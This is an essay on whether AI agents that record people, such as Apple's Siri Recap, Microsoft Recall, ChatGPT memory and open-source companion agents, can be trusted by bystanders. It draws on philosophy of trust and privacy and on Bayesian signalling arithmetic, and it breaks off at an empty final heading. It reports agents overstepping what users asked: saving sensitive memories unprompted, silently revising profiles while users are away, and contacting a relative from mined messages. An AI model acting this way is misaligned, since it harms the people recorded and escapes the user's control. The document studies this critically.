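# Whether an AI agent that records everything can be trusted by the people it observes

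## Who observes, who is observed, and what trust would require

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that keeps information, uses tools and takes actions over many steps for someone. Agents now listen through watches, pendants and phones, look through glasses, and read screens, messages and calendars. They can transcribe, summarise and store what they take in, much of it from people other than the agent's owner. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that follow human conversation in the background to offer help, warns that in public such a device may record passers-by who neither know nor consent. It also cites research from 2019 in which fewer than half of the people asked would feel comfortable letting an always-listening device record them. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reported that several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, had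 restricted smart glasses, and that AI wearables might not catch on if the public doesn't trust them.

On the last Monday of November 2026, the journalist Joseph Cox was testing Siri Recap, an Apple feature that listens in the background and writes AI summaries of nearby talk. A barista chatting with him mentioned how he had got a cheaper copy of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, not knowing that Cox's Apple Watch was transcribing the conversation. About ten minutes later, a written summary that mentioned the cheaper copy appeared on Cox's watch and phone. While Cox sat typing in a corner, the feature also summarised what the barista said to other patrons about holiday plans, a drunken outing and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lives. Cox describes the test in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026).

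Cox is the user, the person the agent works for. The barista and the other patrons are bystanders, people the agent observes who did not choose it. An observed party is anyone whose words, image, messages or behaviour the agent takes in, so the term covers Cox as well as the bystanders. Apple is the provider, the company that supplies the device or the model and may hold or review its data. The agent is the watch together with the software that turns speech into summaries.

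This agent does little besides write things down. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Umang Bhatt imagines one that does more. The agent needs its user's Social Security number, but the user is stuck in a meeting. It has learned from old messages that the user's mother also has the number and tends to answer her phone, so it calls her. She never installed the agent and has never seen the information about her that it is acting on.

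In the café, Cox knew that the recording was on and could read the result, though he was shocked to find details in it that he had not consciously heard. Apple knows how its software selects what to keep. The barista knew none of this. This is an information asymmetry, in which one side knows what the agent captures, keeps and uses, and the other cannot find out. *Signaling Games* (2007) sets out the standard model of such a gap, in which an informed player chooses a message and an uninformed player chooses how to act on it. The barista was worse off than that uninformed player because he got no message. Silent recording is capture that gives the observed party no sign they would notice and understand.

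Older kinds of recording are seldom so one-sided. Glenn Fleishman, in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), describes a gym whose signs forbid live streaming and ask members who film their workouts to keep other people out of the shot. Such rules can work because everyone in the room can see a raised phone.

### Noticeable, true, answerable

Arguments about these devices tend to conflate three questions: whether people can notice the recording, whether the recorder's promise is true, and whether anyone is accountable if it is false. A good answer to one settles very little about the others.

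Many wearables have a light that shows when they are recording. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objects in EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything* that the light is small, that people might miss it, and that not everyone knows what it means. Even if all of that were fixed, people nearby would know that a microphone or camera was on, but not how long the provider keeps the material or who reads the summary.

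Whether the promise was true is a separate question, and the answer depends on how definite the promise was. Apple writes in its documentation, which Cox quotes, that Siri Recap uses cues such as the length and intelligibility of speech to "prioritize" conversations the wearer takes part in over those of people passing by. Cox's watch summarised other people's conversations anyway, and he concludes that the description does not match reality. That conclusion may be a little hasty, because a watch that usually favours its wearer's conversations and sometimes stores a stranger's has not clearly broken a promise to prioritise. The bigger problem is that the wording gives a bystander almost nothing to hold Apple to. A promise such as "The watch discards any conversation its wearer has not joined" could be broken, so somebody could check it, perhaps with hardware that proves which software is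 running.

The people behind a recorder are accountable when someone can question what they did, judge it and require a remedy. The barista could hardly begin to do this, because he doesn't know that a summary exists and so has no reason to ask Cox to delete it or to complain to Apple. He could remain in that position even if the device worked as its maker promised for years.

### Trust and reliance

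The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, people may keep buying there because they have to eat and expect fear of the new security guards to deter the poisoner. They rely on that fear, and perhaps on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on him. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

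Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", so the trusted person remains able to do harm. She adds that A usually trusts B with a particular valued thing, C, and that B has some discretion in looking after it. B can fail by taking on too much, like the babysitter in her example who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting.

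The babysitter is a good model for what happened in the café. The barista entrusted a remark to a stranger on the usual understanding that the stranger might enjoy it, forget it or repeat it to a friend. Storing a summary that the stranger can look up whenever he likes goes beyond that understanding, however friendly his intentions. Baier also suggests that proper trust should survive both parties' becoming aware of it, and the barista probably would not have stayed at ease if he had glanced at the watch. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and that most later philosophers ignore the second, milder description. "Let down" seems closer to what the barista would feel, since the two were strangers.

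Some philosophers deny that good will distinguishes trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the objections. For example, people seem to trust strangers without presuming good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. On Katherine Hawley's rival account, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, whatever their motive. The commitment can be to someone other than the person who trusts. If a friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, you can trust the friend to keep that promise.

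It is less clear how this applies to machines. A watch has no good will to count on. If its filter fails and it stores a stranger's phone call, people will complain that it malfunctioned, much as they would about an alarm clock. For more capable agents, the question is open. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes no stance on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but it recommends that developers whose safety case treats the system purely as a tool talk about its reliability. It ties honesty to trust and reserves the term for cases where people treat the system as a fit target of trust, as one proposal for Anthropic's model Claude does. An agent that decides for itself what to pass on to whom has something like the discretion Baier describes, so people will probably find it more natural to speak of trusting such an agent than of trusting a watch.

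Even then, a person or company has to put things right when the agent gets it wrong, at least for now. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates, including those with developers, deployers and lawmakers. This seems the better description of the bystander's position. The barista relies on the watch to work as designed, but if he trusts anyone with his remark, he trusts Cox. Apple falls somewhere in between. A bystander can rely on its concern for its reputation, much as customers can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. Its public statements about what Siri Recap keeps are closer to commitments in Hawley's sense. Apple makes them to its customers, but a bystander can count on them too, as far as their wording allows.

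None of these parties could earn trust through good intentions alone. In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, Baier describes trust as including a belief in the other's competence as well as their good will. The stray summaries in the café look like a failure of competence, and nothing in Cox's account suggests that anyone at Apple wanted to know about the patrons' holidays.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. Proofs and audits therefore reduce how much trust a bystander needs, but they do not produce trust in Baier's sense. They are still useful, because someone who has a few seconds to assess a stranger across a counter cannot judge good will and would do better with something to rely on.

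### A simple test

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the decision to trust as a bet. What matters is the chance of winning, the amount to win and the amount to lose. For talk near a recorder, let p be the probability that the recorder behaves as promised, b the benefit of speaking freely, and h the harm if the recorder does not behave as promised. "Recorder" has to mean the agent together with its user and its provider, since any of them can break the promise. If keeping quiet counts as zero, speaking freely is worthwhile when

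p·b > (1 − p)·h

which is the same as saying that p must exceed h/(b + h).

If b = 1 and h = 20, a breach would hurt twenty times as much as the chat is worth, and p must exceed 20/21, or about 0.952. The numbers here and below are illustrative, but the test does become demanding when a breach would hurt much more than staying silent. If the agent, the user and the provider each kept the promise 97% of the time, independently of one another, p would be only 0.913. To reach 0.952, each would need to keep it about 98.4% of the time.

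Suppose the bystander starts with p = 0.90, which is generous for a stranger's device. The expected result of speaking freely is still a loss, 0.90 − 0.10 × 20 = −1.1. Then someone offers an assurance, as Ed Hardy (2026) does in *Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap sound creepy* by telling readers that privacy is built into the new watch features. How much should such an assurance raise the bystander's p?

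How much a recorder's assurance should raise a bystander's trust depends on how often dishonest recorders would give the same assurance. Suppose honest recorders give it 99% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time. If the bystander starts with a 0.90 probability that the recorder is honest, the odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.80, about 1.24, which gives 11.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.918. The assurance raises the probability only slightly, so the bystander should still keep quiet.

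If a check replaces the assurance, and honest recorders pass it 99% of the time and dishonest ones 5% of the time, the multiplier becomes 19.8. The odds that the recorder is honest rise to 178 to 1, so p is 0.994, and speaking freely has an expected gain of about 0.88.

Honest recorders behave identically in the two cases. The difference comes from how often a dishonest one passes, so an assurance helps only if a dishonest recorder would find it hard to give. With these figures, any statement that dishonest recorders manage to make more than about 45% of the time leaves p below the 0.952 threshold. Repeating a weak assurance does not help much either, because reaching the threshold would take four independent ones, and four statements from one company's marketing department are not independent.

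Economists study this problem in markets where buyers cannot judge quality. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) notes that dishonest sellers turn language into cheap talk. In its model, the presence of some sellers who mean what they say is not enough by itself to make trade more likely. The usual remedy is a signal that costs a dishonest party more than it could gain by cheating. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann) gives the example of a three-year guarantee on a used car, which a dealer selling bad cars cannot afford to offer. Among people who vouch for others, Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose credibility if their advice proves wrong, from guarantors, who lose money. A company that had to pay bystanders whenever its recorder violated the company's promises would be in the guarantor's position, which would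 make those promises more credible.

The laboratory evidence only partly fits the theory. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran trust games in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which players could pay to signal that they were worth trusting. The chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. They suggest that many players behaved decently despite a selfish reason to cheat, so signals were less useful for telling players apart. Something similar may hold for recorders where the stakes are small. With h = 5, the threshold is 0.833, and a bystander who starts at 0.90 needs no check. But the stakes can be higher, as when Cox's watch summarised his partner's therapy session over the Thanksgiving weekend. If h is 200 for a conversation like that, the threshold rises to 0.995, and even the strict check falls just short of it.

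All this assumes a person who is deciding whether to speak. Coleman describes placing trust as voluntarily putting something of one's own at another's disposal. The barista made no such decision because he did not know about the watch, and even if he had, he could hardly have stopped talking to customers while working behind a counter. The patrons were not talking to Cox, and the woman whose family's city ended up in the summary may not have been in the room. For people in their position, the test shows when trust would be warranted, but it cannot show that they consented. p could be 0.994 without anyone having asked them, and people who did agree to a recording may have agreed to a bad bet.

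## How agents capture, summarise and remember people

Apple's software turned the patrons' talk into text, deleted the sound and, if it worked as designed, cut the text to less than half its length before a summary appeared on Cox's phone. The phone still showed the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lives. Other recorders keep different material: Microsoft's Recall saves pictures of a computer screen, and ChatGPT saves notes on the people who write to it. To judge any recorder, the people it observes would have to know what it ultimately keeps and who can read it.

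### Sound

In September 2026, Apple announced two listening features for its watches. Live Rewind shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text, and Siri Recap, which Cox used in the café, writes summaries through the day. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasted them with gadgets that record entire conversations. Snell (2026) reported in *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* that both features arrived in the first developer beta of watchOS 27.3 on 3 November. They still required test versions of Apple's software on 5 December, according to Maxam's *Apple Watch update brings new AI feature that summarizes everything you hear* (2026). Both are off until the wearer turns them on. Apple does not offer them in China or, at first, in the European Union.

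Live Rewind is the simpler of the two. The watch's microphones send sound to a buffer in the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that works separately from the rest of the system. Apple says that the operating system, apps, the wearer and Apple itself cannot access the audio there. New sound constantly replaces old sound, according to a privacy paper quoted by 9to5Mac, and Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) gives the buffer's length as 15 seconds. If the wearer presses the watch's crown twice, the watch and phone transcribe those seconds word for word. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. If the wearer asks Siri, the text goes to Apple's servers for processing. The wearer can therefore decide to transcribe a remark after hearing it. The double press sounds a chime,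 but by then the speaker has already made the remark.

Siri Recap listens without a button press, either all day or at the hours and places the wearer chooses. The Secure Exclave in the watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the one in the wearer's iPhone, where software decrypts it, transcribes it and condenses the transcript. Apple says the devices delete the audio as soon as they have processed it. The condensed transcript keeps the topics but leaves out filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the conversation's tone.

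The phone then sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers that, according to the company, store nothing and are open to checks by outside experts. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), summarising Cox's article, reports that the phone also sends context, including calendar events and the wearer's city. An AI model on the servers writes the summary and returns it to the wearer's devices. The summary stays in the Siri app, encrypted so that only the wearer can read it, and disappears after one, three or seven days unless the wearer saves it. The wearer can also edit it or export it to another app such as Notes, but the other people whose talk was summarised cannot read, save, edit or export it. Apple's documentation gives no deletion date for exported copies.

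Based on this design, Apple tells customers that there is nothing to hand over if anyone asks, "because no recording exists". Cox calls a similar line in the Watch app disingenuous, since Apple's other documentation describes devices that record audio and then delete it. The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) had already made much the same complaint in September. The blogger reasons that the watch must keep something because a summary needs context, and that if it keeps a transcript, even briefly, that is a type of recording. Apple's documentation does describe a transcript inside the phone's Secure Exclave.

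Part of the disagreement is over what "recording" means, and the law may adopt its own definition. If a recording is a sound file that someone can play back, Cox's test doesn't contradict Apple's statement. But a barista who read that statement would probably conclude, wrongly, that his words were gone.

Apple also compares a recap to notes that a person might jot down after a conversation. The comparison doesn't fit the café, where Cox found details in the summary that he had not consciously heard and so could not have jotted down.

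At home the watch picked up more sensitive material. Cox had set Siri Recap to run all day, and it summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. Cox reports that his partner said "Oh Jesus" on seeing the therapy summary, which included specifics. According to Bot Mutiny, the partner also said the summary did not accurately reflect the session. Apple tries to keep some things out of recaps, such as financial data, government ID numbers and language that promotes self-harm, but warns that the filter can miss some of them. Its published examples of filtered material do not include health or therapy, and a name stays in if someone says it aloud.

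This was one reporter's test of unfinished software, so it can't show how often such things happen. The café summaries may not have been mistakes. Apple's documentation says the watch will favour conversations that the wearer takes part in, but it also describes a feature that summarises whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer. Its example is a lecture in a quiet room, where the wearer says nothing. While Cox sat typing, the barista's chat with other customers was probably the most audible conversation around him, in which case the watch was working as documented. When Cox asked Apple about the strangers' conversations, the company repeated the lines about audibility and the lecture.

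Siri Recap does not identify speakers, which spares people nearby a transcript with their names against each line but may also make the watch worse at leaving them out. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, relays the view of Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, that software which doesn't learn the wearer's voice has a harder time telling when the wearer is in a conversation. Song's own watch summarised TikTok videos she was watching as if they were part of her life.

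Deleting the audio has a similar drawback. It protects Cox's partner from having the session replayed, but it also destroys the best evidence of any errors in the summary. Summarising strips out tone, so a sarcastic remark about quitting a job could end up as a plan to quit, with no audio left to reveal the sarcasm.

### Screens

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for running AI models locally. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds if the screen has changed, and keeps the original screenshots. Software on the computer reads the text in each one and adds it to an index, so that the user can later search for a phrase from an email, or describe a picture, and return to the moment when it was on the screen.

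The first design of Recall alarmed security researchers. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default. Kevin Beaumont examined an early version and found that it stored the extracted text in a database that other software running under the user's account could read. Malware on the machine could have copied a searchable history of nearly everything the owner had looked at. Microsoft pulled Recall from the June 2024 launch of the new computers and rebuilt it.

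In the rebuilt version, Recall saves nothing until the user opts in. It encrypts the screenshots and the index, processes them in an isolated part of the system, and requires a face, a fingerprint or a PIN before showing them. A filter is designed to skip passwords and card numbers. Users can exclude particular apps and websites, delete what Recall has saved, or remove the feature. Microsoft released this version for Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. The company says that the screenshots stay on the computer and that it does not use them to train AI.

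All these changes protect the Recall user. Somebody who emails that user, sends them a photo or appears in a video call with them can end up in the index without being asked, because only the user has to opt in. The messaging app Signal offers disappearing messages, but a timer that deletes a message from both people's devices does not delete a screenshot of it in Recall. In May 2025 Signal therefore began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. By December 2026 it was also adding restrictions on phones. Bot Mutiny reports that the app now limits screen captures on iOS 27, and does so on Android if an AI assistant seems to be reading the screen. Signal's users have this protection only because the app's developers decided to resist, and nobody does the same for a person writing an ordinary email.

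### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Agent memory is information that an agent stores and brings back in later sessions. ChatGPT's older memory system, now called legacy memory, saved short written entries, and the data users could export from their accounts showed when each entry was saved. Two teams used donated exports to find out who had prompted each save. They searched the user's message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget".

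*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The exports from 65 of them contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had made all but 84 of these entries (96%) without an explicit request.

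Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise with exports collected in February 2026 from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. Of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users, 95.36% were automatic.

Such close agreement across different populations and separately built word lists suggests the figure is about right. But it counts entries saved without a detected command, and users may have wanted some of them. Someone who writes "I'm vegetarian, so no more chicken recipes" probably hopes ChatGPT will remember, yet both methods would most likely count the resulting entry as automatic. OpenAI's documentation also told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and Dash and colleagues accept that the practice was consistent with this policy.

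The findings on sensitive information are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to users that it trained ChatGPT not to save such information unless they asked. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the 2,050 entries, or about 144, contained what the GDPR calls special-category data, such as health or religion. Health information appeared in the saved memories of 35% of participants. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without a detected request. The exact number is uncertain because an AI model did the labelling, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

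About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over major career decisions. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written.

Zaman and Hoque add that saving a remark can change what it means. For example, a person asks about a cough and a fever one evening, and the saved memory records a persistent dry cough as a lasting fact about them. Their classifier also attributed every symptom to the user unless the user clearly said otherwise. A parent who described a child's rash without mentioning the child would have been counted as the patient, so the figures can't show how much ChatGPT stored about people who never used it.

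They also argue that memory disproportionately retains high-risk health information, but their numbers hardly support this. They report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, against 21% of conversations. But they gave 82% of the entries the lowest risk score, which their scoring guide reserves for text with no personal health data. By those scores, only about 18% of entries contained any, slightly less than the share of conversations. High-risk material made up about 3.6% of both entries and conversations. The better-supported concern is that memory keeps information people disclosed only in passing.

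Both audits describe a system that is no longer the default. OpenAI has since introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations at once. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 users saw a "Memory Summary" by default instead of the separate entries, although they could switch back. As far as the two researchers could tell, exports no longer contained the entries either. Their counting method depended on matching each entry to a message, so outsiders could not simply repeat it on the new system.

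Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI system to forget something they had told it. Users can try to make ChatGPT forget, but the available controls suit this situation badly. Turning memory off also loses the useful entries, and users can delete a single item only after discovering that it is there. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but users have to choose it at the start, and they usually regret sharing something only later.

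Some of what people wanted forgotten, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, falls outside the usual legal lists of sensitive data. The survey can't show how common such regrets are, since it only included people who had one. Xu and colleagues then built a filter that lets users name whole categories to keep out of memory in advance. The assistant can use a conversation in those categories to answer the current question, but does not store it in memory. Fifteen people who tried the filter found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. The user still chose the categories, even for anything said about someone else.

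### Agents that write while the user is away

ChatGPT's older system saved its entries during conversations, but some agents also save entries when nobody is talking to them. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, which present the agent as a friend, partner or character, and four were assistants for everyday tasks. One was offered for both purposes, and three were reusable components. The researchers did not run any of the software, so they can show how developers set it up but not how it behaves.

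Some agents can change their memory while the user is away. In the companion pulse, a timer called a heartbeat wakes the model, which can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the program saves a short note about the episode and supplies it to the model at later heartbeats. If the user leaves the app closed for an afternoon, the assistant Sentient can run maintenance that merges duplicate records, resolves contradictions and may revise its description of the user. OpenClaw, another assistant, has an optional job that turns recently recalled material into a lasting memory file without notifying the user. Returning users may get different answers and have no way to see what the agent changed.

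The projects also differ in what they accept as evidence about a person. GAIA, an assistant, accepts the user's statements but excludes the model's own claims, so that the model's guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion, stores impressions that the model forms, and its prompt suggests that silence may be a sign of restraint and a long absence a sign of coldness. If a user spent a week in hospital, Miru could interpret the silence as a loss of affection.

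An agent may keep information after it becomes outdated, is marked as deleted or fades from memory. Pulse and GAIA keep outdated facts alongside the current ones. Leon, an assistant, marks a record as deleted but removes it permanently only after a retention period. In the memory component Ombre Brain, memories fade under a formula based on their importance, their emotional intensity and how often the agent recalls them. An intense moment that the user would most like to lose may therefore fade slowest. The program moves faded memories to an archive instead of erasing them.

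Limits on what an agent does are firm when the developer enforces them in code and soft when they are only in the prompt. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model proposes. GAIA relies on a prompt instruction for the model to end a mistakenly triggered background run without notifying the user, and no code enforces it. In the dylan-heartbeat project, the model has to output a particular marker to stay silent, and the program pushes any other output to the user's phone.

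A user's refusal can also be firm or soft. If a user declines a game, the companion agent N.E.K.O is coded to wait longer before inviting them again. Miru records the user's reactions to earlier messages in its account of the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user this account.

These examples concern unwanted messages, but the same distinction applies to recording. A developer can write "Do not save what guests say" into the prompt, which the model may or may not follow, or write code that discards guests' speech before it reaches the model, which works regardless of what the model does. A guest talking to the agent could not tell which the developer had chosen.

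Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. All were women between 19 and 37, and nine described the agent as a romantic partner, so their views may not be typical. Although they knew how their agents worked, some set firm limits only after something had gone wrong. One gave her agent read-only access after it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another said she would probably refuse her agent a camera even if every image stayed on her own machine, because she would want to look her best in front of it. Better storage rules would not address her objection to being seen.

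### "No recording" and "no record"

A summary is easier to pass on than a sound file because it is short, searchable and easy for other programs to read. If Cox exported the café summary to Notes and let an AI assistant read his notes, the patrons' holiday plans could enter that assistant's memory and stay there after Siri Recap had deleted the original. The assistant might then combine them with other information or draw a conclusion from them. The patrons would then have trouble showing that the information came from them, let alone that the watch had misheard.

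Some inferences are not based on a recording. ChatGPT's entry about a fear of failure came from typed conversation, and Miru's prompt invites the model to interpret a user's silence. Someone who disputes an impression of coldness that the model formed while they were away has no recording to check it against.

A company can truthfully say there is no recording once the audio is gone, but a record may still exist in the transcript, the summary, any exported copies and whatever other agents concluded from them. For Siri Recap, Apple claims only that there is no recording. It could hardly claim that there is no record, since people turn the feature on to get one.

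## Whether silent recording wrongs people, and what telling them changes

Nothing in Cox's account suggests that the barista lost anything because of the watch. If Cox had not published his article, the summary might have expired within a week without the barista ever learning of it. The café is therefore a good example for people who think silent recording does no wrong if it has no consequences.

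The philosopher Stanley Benn argued the opposite in *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons*, an essay from 1971 that an anthology reprinted in 1984. In his view, secret observation wrongs people even if nothing follows, because it falsifies their understanding of their own situation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People choose what to say and do partly by who they think can see or hear them.
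2. A secret observer knowingly makes that belief false and lets them go on choosing by it.
3. Respecting people as choosers means not doing this to them for reasons they could not share.

So the observer has already wronged them, whatever happens next. Benn's essay opens with a couple who retreat into the bushes, expecting nobody to see them, when they may have been in full view of passers-by. Someone who hides nearby to watch them is exploiting their mistake, while a passer-by who happens to glance over has done nothing to them.

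Unlike in the bushes example, the barista knew that Cox could hear him. But he assumed his words were ordinary talk, which people half hear and mostly forget, and didn't know that Cox's watch was turning them into text. If he would have kept the cheap game to himself had he known, Benn's argument applies directly. If he would have said the same thing anyway, his complaint is weaker, though he could still object that Cox had decided the matter for him.

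A critic can reply that people are wrong about their audience all the time. The barista would also be wrong about a customer with an exceptional memory, or a novelist who goes home and writes the conversation down, and few people would accuse either of wronging him. This is a good reply to the view that any false belief about an audience is enough to wrong someone, but it works less well where the observer depends on the false belief. Cox was at most careless if he would happily have mentioned the watch, but if he kept quiet because the barista would have stopped talking, he used the barista's ignorance to get something the barista would not have given him. Even then, he may have had a reason the barista could accept afterwards, since his article warned other people about the feature.

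Apple did not deceive this particular barista, but it designed a feature that listens all day without any sign to the people nearby, and it could predict that many of them would be mistaken about whether it was listening.

Benn's argument explains why secret observation is wrong, but not why it might be bad for someone who never finds out. In an essay for The Point, Lowry Pressly considers a hacking victim who never discovers the intrusion, and suggests that the answer may be that a person's self depends partly on how other people see them. That is why people keep most of their thoughts to themselves and act differently at work and at home. On that view, the summary could be bad for the barista simply because it gave someone else a version of him that he had not offered.

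In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, bases the harm on what the victim experiences. He discusses a stranger who has private photographs of a woman. This may distress her even if it does her no practical harm, and Posner counts distress as a harm whether or not it is rational. She has a stronger grievance if the stranger blackmails her or publishes the photographs. But she can be distressed only if she finds out. If distress and practical damage were the only harms, a recorder who kept the secret would do no harm and whoever told her would, which seems to blame the wrong person.

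### Machines that sort and machines that act

Posner is better known in this debate for arguing that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He wrote this in a 2005 Washington Post op-ed, which the blog TeachPrivacy quoted and criticised. He reasoned that a computer is not sentient, so nobody learns anything about a person when a program searches their messages for names and phone numbers. In his view, the program even protects most people, because it keeps their messages away from human readers. In a later passage that Young (2006) quotes, Posner added that an intelligence officer who wanted to scrutinise a conversation the program had selected would face legal limits. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, records a joke based on the same view of machines, that people should mind a computer in their inbox no more than a dog that sees them undressed.

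In *Posner forgets himself*, Healy (2005) granted that computers are not sentient but thought Posner ignored security agencies' tendency to watch everyone because they can. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that surveillance counts only when a person looks. He pointed to the British agency GCHQ, which had collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users.

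In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), Kevin Macnish defends a view similar to Posner's but more careful. On his access account, people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If she hasn't opened it, he has lost no privacy, even though he had no control over the diary for that half hour.

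Macnish then supposes that the owner is a public figure. A stranger might read the diary out of curiosity, deny having read it and never mention it again. Or she might leave it unread, guess from the owner's face that it contains something damaging, and demand £100,000 to keep quiet. According to Macnish, only the curious reader has taken away any of the owner's privacy, but the bluffing blackmailer has done more harm because she has destroyed the owner's security.

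Control accounts hold that people lose privacy when they lose control of their information, whether or not anyone reads it. Julie Inness imagines hiding under her bed to escape a peeping Tom. He never sees her, yet she thinks he has invaded her privacy by forcing her to hide. Macnish replies that the man has invaded a private space by looking into the bedroom, and that forcing someone to hide is a different kind of wrong.

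If Cox had never opened the café summary, the two accounts would disagree about whether the patrons had lost privacy. A control theorist could say they lost it once the watch had stored their conversation, while Macnish would say they had not lost any yet. But Cox did read the summary, and even Posner would have to count that as a person seeing their conversation. His argument can excuse the watch's processing, but not the summary, because a summary is meant to be read.

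Posner's argument also assumes that a machine only sorts information for a person who will then act on it. Freedom to Tinker gives a counterexample from ordinary email, where Google's servers make decisions based on the contents of a message that only the recipient reads. AI agents go much further. Bhatt's imaginary agent phones its user's mother because of what it found in old messages, even though no human has looked at the information about her.

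People mind a human reading their email largely because the reader can draw conclusions, tell others and act on what they learn. An agent can do all three without being sentient. A dog that sees the same email is harmless because it cannot understand it or tell anyone. An essay by the ACLU, the US civil liberties organisation, adds that a more intelligent observer can pick up more information, and subtler information. A program that searches for phone numbers will miss a hint that someone is about to leave their job, but a current AI model may well catch it.

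Macnish could still say that the agent wrongs the mother in some way that isn't an invasion of privacy. He may be right not to call it that, but the distinction would make little difference to her.

### Holding the record

Macnish thinks losing control of information is bad mainly because of the risk. He borrows a method from Hélène Hermansson, Sven Ove Hansson and Jonathan Wolff, which is to ask who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. While the diary is in its owner's bag, the owner fills all three roles. Once a stranger has it, the stranger decides what to do with it and could profit, while the owner is the one who could be harmed. Macnish thinks this arrangement is often the most troubling, because someone who can profit by putting another person at risk has little reason to be careful. The barista is in much the same position as the diary's owner. Cox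 benefits from the recap, Cox and Apple decide how it works, and the barista and his customers are harmed if it goes wrong.

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the US party) make a stronger claim. They hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. If a record of someone's words or behaviour gives its holder this kind of power, then holding the record is already domination. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies the idea to three groups of people who lose privacy, namely those who then suffer interference, those who know of the loss but suffer nothing further, and those who never learn of it. Before Cox's article came out, the barista was in the third group.

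*How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) extends the argument to states that could carry out mass surveillance, whether or not they do. Extended that far, the argument applies to too many cases. Every customer with a phone could record the barista, and it would be odd to say that they all dominate him before any of them has started recording.

Republicans can answer that only unchecked power dominates, which would permit some records. *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance* (2020) describes state surveillance as a serious potential source of domination but argues that it can serve legitimate republican ends. Similarly, a recorder's user has less power over people who can find out what the record contains and have it deleted. Siri Recap's expiry dates are a partial limit, but the wearer can override them by saving the summary, and the barista has no say in this.

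How much this matters depends on the relationship. Cox could do little to the barista with a note about a drunken outing. But a manager with a year of summaries of an employee's conversations, or a jealous partner with summaries of everything said at home, can bring up old remarks whenever it suits them. The bluffing blackmailer suggests that where silent recorders are common, someone can also say "My watch was on" when it wasn't, and the other person can't check.

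### If everyone records everyone

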